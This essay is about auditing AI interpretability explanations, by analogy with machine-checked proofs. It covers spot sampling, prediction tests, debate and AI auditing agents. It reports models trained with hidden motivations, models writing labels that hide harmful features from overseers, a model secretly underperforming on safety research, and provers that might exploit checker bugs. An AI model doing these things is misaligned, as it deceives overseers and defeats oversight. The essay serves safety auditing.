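According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to 1,834 configurations and having a program check each one, as *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026) recounts. No one could repeat this work by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through and verify it. He thought Appel and Haken had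 filled a gap in their argument with an experiment by running a computer. The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader, since students cannot follow many proofs that their teachers accept.

Part of the worry was practical. Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* that running a program several times is weak evidence that it is right, because a programming mistake gives the same wrong answer every time. In 2000, his team proved that part of a later version of the program was correct. To settle whether they had correctly stated what the program was supposed to do, they then formalized the whole theorem, writing out every logical step in a language that a computer can check, and finished in 2005. The formal proof shows that whenever a certain procedure returns yes for a configuration, that configuration has the required property. The computer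 then runs the procedure, so the proof doesn't have to list the cases, of which the largest configurations have about 20 million each.

AI systems now write such proofs much faster than people can read them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, which AI produced in 11 days.

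On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems.) On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of the same statements in about 76,000 lines. At ten seconds a line, the original would take about 24 years of full-time work to read, and the rewritten version about five weeks.

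The short version is about 224 times smaller, but mathematicians can be just as sure of it because the computer checked it from scratch against the same statements. Nobody can check a pruned attribution graph this way, so a reader has only a score for how much is missing.

Our ability to check proofs is now far ahead of our ability to understand them. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives human readers a 265-page working guide, but the guide's argument still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. No known proof of the four-colour theorem lets a reader see why four colours are enough. An auditor could accept a similar gap in understanding for the claim "this model is safe" if a computer had checked it.

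### What people still read

Someone has to read the statement of the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would be found, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it. A correct proof may also prove a different theorem from the one claimed. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

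The definitions matter as much as the statement. A Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a very large theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect because experts had already vetted its statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms and that all 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official copies, so nobody had altered a definition.

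Finally, people have to trust the kernel, the small program that checks each step. In July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and a second checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The second checker's bug had already been fixed, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) is more sceptical of second checkers, and its author knows of no case in which one caught an error the kernel had missed.

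Lean's developers responded by formally proving that one of the checkers, or kernels, is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes this kernel and a translation of it into another programming language, which guards against faults in the software that runs it. People must still trust mostly set theory and that both versions are unlikely to run into the same fault. The shortened Riemann proof passed all six kernels that Rubinstein ran. These precautions matter more now that AI writes the proofs, because an AI system might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an AI system try this unasked.

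None of this certifies an explanation in ordinary language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that no program can reliably resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. One of their examples is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They argue that its Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof can still be correct, but a reader who wants to rely on the written proof has to check it separately.

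### The missing statement

For a small network, an auditor can have everything that a mathematician has. For a language model, the auditor usually has none of it:

| What people check | Accuracy of a network that finds the largest number | "This language model is not deceptive" |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The network is right on at least 95% of a listed set of inputs | No agreed formal version |
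| Definitions | "Right" means that the output equals the largest input | "Deceptive", "believes", and the label of every feature |
| Checker | A short calculation that anyone can rerun | No program that can accept or reject a labelled graph |

One could define deception as producing a statement that the model represents as false. "Represents as false" also needs a definition, perhaps that a certain detector reads above 0.5. A proof could then establish that the model never produces a statement while the detector reads above 0.5, but this would be a theorem about the detector. If the detector misses some lies, the theorem is true but easier to prove than the intended claim, like a misstated conjecture. Experts can spot a misstated conjecture because they know the intended statement, but researchers don't agree on what a formal definition of deception should contain.

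Feature labels have the same problem on a smaller scale. A feature is a list of numbers to which someone has attached an English label, such as "Texas". A computer can test a few labels completely, such as the one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. But no one has a complete list of texts about Texas, let alone of texts about deceiving a user.

Some safety claims can be stated formally, such as the claim that a model never outputs a particular password. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues give bounds of this kind, but so far only for tiny models. For broader claims, an auditor has to use something weaker than a proof.

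### Random spot checks

The simplest substitute is to read a random sample of the explanation's items. If a share p of the items have a defect, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all free of defects is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a defect rate of 1%, 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05, so a sample of 299 items has about a 95% chance of including at least one defect. If none of the 299 has a defect, the auditor can be fairly confident that the defect rate is below 1%, however large the whole set is.

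People who read a random sample of an explanation's nodes can catch common mistakes but will often miss rare ones. If one node in a 500-node graph is wrong, someone who reads 50 nodes has only a 10% chance of finding it.

| What the auditor wants to find | Items to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| A defect that affects 1% of a very large set | 299 |
| The same defect, with a reader who notices half of the defects | 598 |
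| At least one of 5 bad nodes in a graph of 500 | 225 |
| The only bad node in a graph of 500 | 475 |

A low defect rate is less reassuring for an attribution graph than for a batch of screws, because one wrong label can reverse the conclusion drawn from the graph. Screws are interchangeable, so one bad screw in 500 may not matter.

Auditors are more likely to find an influential node if they sample nodes in proportion to their influence on the output. If one node has 5% of the total influence, 59 draws have a 95% chance of including it. A node with 0.1% of the influence would need 2,995 draws, six times the number of nodes in the graph. Backup components often have little influence until something else fails, so weighted sampling makes them even harder to find. Sampling also can't find a component that the graph leaves out.

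Sampling whole graphs makes more sense. At two hours each, reading 299 randomly chosen graphs would take about 600 hours, or 15 weeks for one person. If the reader found no mistakes, probably fewer than 1% of the graphs would contain one that this reader could notice. The auditor has to choose the sample after the developer submits the graphs, because otherwise the developer could take more care over the ones that someone will read.

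### Predictions made in advance

A reader can find a label plausible even when it is wrong. The auditor can avoid relying on that judgement by writing down what the explanation implies for a new prompt or an intervention, then running the model to check the prediction. The auditor needs to read only the part of the explanation that leads to that prediction.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, in one case Russian. Natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into text, produced descriptions suggesting that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, and that word alone might have explained the behaviour, but when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions also led them to faulty training data,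 in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

The champagne test was useful because the two explanations predicted different results. If one explanation gives a result a 90% chance and a rival gives it 80%, each success multiplies the odds in favour of the first by only 90/80, or 1.125, and ten independent successes multiply them by about 3.2. If the rival gives the result a 10% chance, a single success multiplies the odds by 9. An auditor should therefore pay more attention to which rival each prediction could have ruled out than to how many predictions succeeded.

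Tests can fail to rule out a rival explanation that nobody has thought of. The explanation that a small network selects the larger of two numbers, for instance, predicted every output but was wrong. Testing predictions also misses backup mechanisms that stay inactive throughout the tests, and mechanisms that need a trigger no one has tried.

Even a successful prediction may confirm less than it seems to. Researchers cannot directly observe whether a model represents a situation as a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measurements changed in the expected direction. The descriptions mentioned being tested more often on evaluations than in real use, and less often after the researchers made an evaluation more realistic. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such mentions at rates of 26% on a coding benchmark, 16% on a test of destructive actions,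 and under 1% in real conversations.

This is good evidence that the descriptions pick up something related to being tested, but much weaker evidence of the true rates. If the descriptions missed half of all cases, the true rate on the coding benchmark would be 52%, but the order of the three figures would be the same. An auditor could use the figures to compare two evaluations, but could not conclude that the model treats 74% of the coding problems as real work.

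### Interactive proofs and debate

Computer scientists have found ways to check a long calculation without repeating it, even if the person who did it is dishonest. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a much more powerful prover. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that such protocols exist for every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. (Formally, the amount of memory may grow only as a polynomial in the size of the problem.)

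These protocols avoid the weakness of spot checks by spreading each error out. Suppose two lists of 500 numbers should be identical but differ in one place. Comparing 50 random entries finds the difference 10% of the time, and comparing 475 finds it 95% of the time. Alternatively, one can draw a polynomial curve of degree at most 499 through each list. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than 499 points. If the verifier compares them at one random point out of a million, using arithmetic that has only about a million numbers, the chance of seeing a difference is at least 99.95%.

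In principle, a developer could use an interactive proof to show an auditor that software had correctly computed and pruned an attribution graph from a particular model's weights. The auditor would not need to see all the weights or repeat the calculation. The proof would rule out tampering and programming errors at that step. But the theorem assumes an exact claim, random questions that the prover can't predict, and a verifier who can do the last small calculation without error. The proof also can't show that the graph's labels are right, because no calculation determines whether "Texas" is the right word.

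Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to extend the idea to claims that people have to judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which made the better case. If one system defends a graph of 500 nodes and the other objects that node 317 has the wrong label, the judge has to examine only node 317. If a debater finds a backup mechanism that the graph omits, the judge can easily check this by asking someone to ablate the main mechanism and see whether the behaviour survives.

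The 2018 paper proves a result much like Shamir's, in which a judge with limited computing power can settle very hard questions. The proof assumes that both debaters play as well as possible and that the judge reliably decides the final small question. In practice, the opposing debater may fail to find the bad node, and if both debaters are copies of one model, they may overlook the same things. People may also misjudge the final question, as they did with the apartment formula.

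Long arguments are also less reliable than their individual steps. If an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. An honest debater may know that the conclusion is probably wrong but be unable to point to the faulty step, so the judge sees 100 steps that all look fine. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020. A 2025 protocol avoids it, assuming that the conclusion doesn't depend on very small errors in the individual steps. A claim that none of a model's thousands of parts contributes to a behaviour may not meet this condition, because small doubts about each part add up.

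### AI systems as readers

An auditor can also have an AI system read the explanation and report what it finds. The system doesn't get tired and could examine all 500 nodes instead of 50, but the auditor would need to know how often it finds what matters.

Anthropic tested this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to have a hidden motivation, which led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. An auditing agent, itself a language model, investigated the trained model and tried to identify the motivation behind these habits. Agents with natural language autoencoders succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, without seeing the training data that had implanted the motivation. Agents without them succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

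This is at least a fourfold improvement, but it leaves a failure rate of at least 85%. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden motivation, and that agents find it 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If an agent reports nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden motivation falls only from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) ≈ 8.6%.

Running the agent many times helps less than one might expect. If runs were independent, 20 would have a 92% to 96% chance of at least one success. But the runs share a model and tools, so they may fail for the same reasons, and someone still has to recognize the right answer among 20 reports. In an earlier version of the game, from 2025, Anthropic's agent won 13% of the time in a single investigation and 42% when researchers pooled the findings of many. At a 42% detection rate, the chance of a hidden motivation after a clean report would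 still be about 6%.

Other studies suggest that an agent with good tools can still perform poorly. AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, contains 56 models, each trained to hide one of 14 behaviours. Some tools that worked well when tested alone on it did not help an agent that had to decide when and how to use them. Khan and colleagues' circuit-explaining agents were also hard to validate. The problems such agents report are therefore worth following up, but their failure to find a problem is only weak evidence that there is none.

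Another risk is that an agent may accept false statements in the descriptions. An agent working alone would need to confirm its findings by other methods, as Anthropic's researchers try to do.

All of this assumes that the AI reader is trying to help. In a 2025 experiment, Simon Lermen and colleagues showed that language models could write feature labels that hid harmful features from an overseer while still scoring well as explanations. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. An auditor can test for this by planting known faults in some explanations and measuring how many the AI reader reports, but a reader that can tell which faults were planted might behave differently on the real ones.

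Mathematicians don't have to trust the AI system that writes a proof, because a separate program checks every step. Auditors can get some of the same protection by asking AI readers for evidence that others can test. For example, once the descriptions had pointed researchers towards the faulty training data behind the Russian answers, anyone with access could open the files and see the mismatch. A report that an agent found no problems gives auditors nothing comparable to check.

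### What an unread explanation can support

To check a contribution claim (that a mechanism played a part in one output), an auditor needs to read only the few parts of the explanation the claim refers to and intervene on the original model. The intervention tests the mechanism directly, so it arguably doesn't matter who or what found it. A sceptic would object that the intervention confirms the mechanism's effect but not its label, as with the misnamed "urgent medication reminders" cluster. Testing the label on a few unrelated prompts would address much of this worry, so auditors can reasonably accept contribution claims that pass both tests.

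A coverage claim is a claim that a mechanism accounts for a behaviour on a stated set of inputs. Supporting one also requires testing inputs drawn at random from that set. At best, 299 successful tests support the claim for at least 99% of the set, even if the full explanation has millions of parts. If each test is an intervention that would have failed under the main rival explanations, the auditor doesn't have to rely on anyone's reading of the explanation. AI readers can also search for exceptions, and each one they find is easy to confirm.

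One objection is that the result holds only for the set of inputs the auditor sampled from. Users change what they ask, attackers look for unusual prompts, and a developer may update the model. Each tenfold cut in the required error rate also takes about ten times as many tests. Software can run millions of tests if it can also judge the results, but people can't read that many graphs. An auditor can therefore accept a coverage claim that states its set of inputs, its error rate and when it expires, such as at the next model update.

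None of the substitutes can establish an absence claim, meaning a claim that nothing in the model produces a certain behaviour on any input. Each can find a problem, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out. One strong argument for optimism is that formal proof has advanced quickly. Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis both have complete Lean proofs that AI wrote in 2026, so the labour of proving things about networks may soon be much less of an obstacle. If a safety property can be stated exactly, such as never outputting a certain password, an auditor may one day be able to accept a proof of it that no person has read.

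Sceptics seem right for now that faster proving doesn't help when there is no formal statement to prove, and that some reliable networks may have no proof short enough to be useful. Claims such as "this model has no hidden goals" have no formal version, and the best published auditing agents usually miss a hidden motivation that researchers have planted. An auditor should not accept such a claim based on an explanation that no one has read, even if every spot check found no problems. The auditor can ask the developer to replace it with a coverage claim, or to limit what the model can do so that safety doesn't depend on the claim being true.
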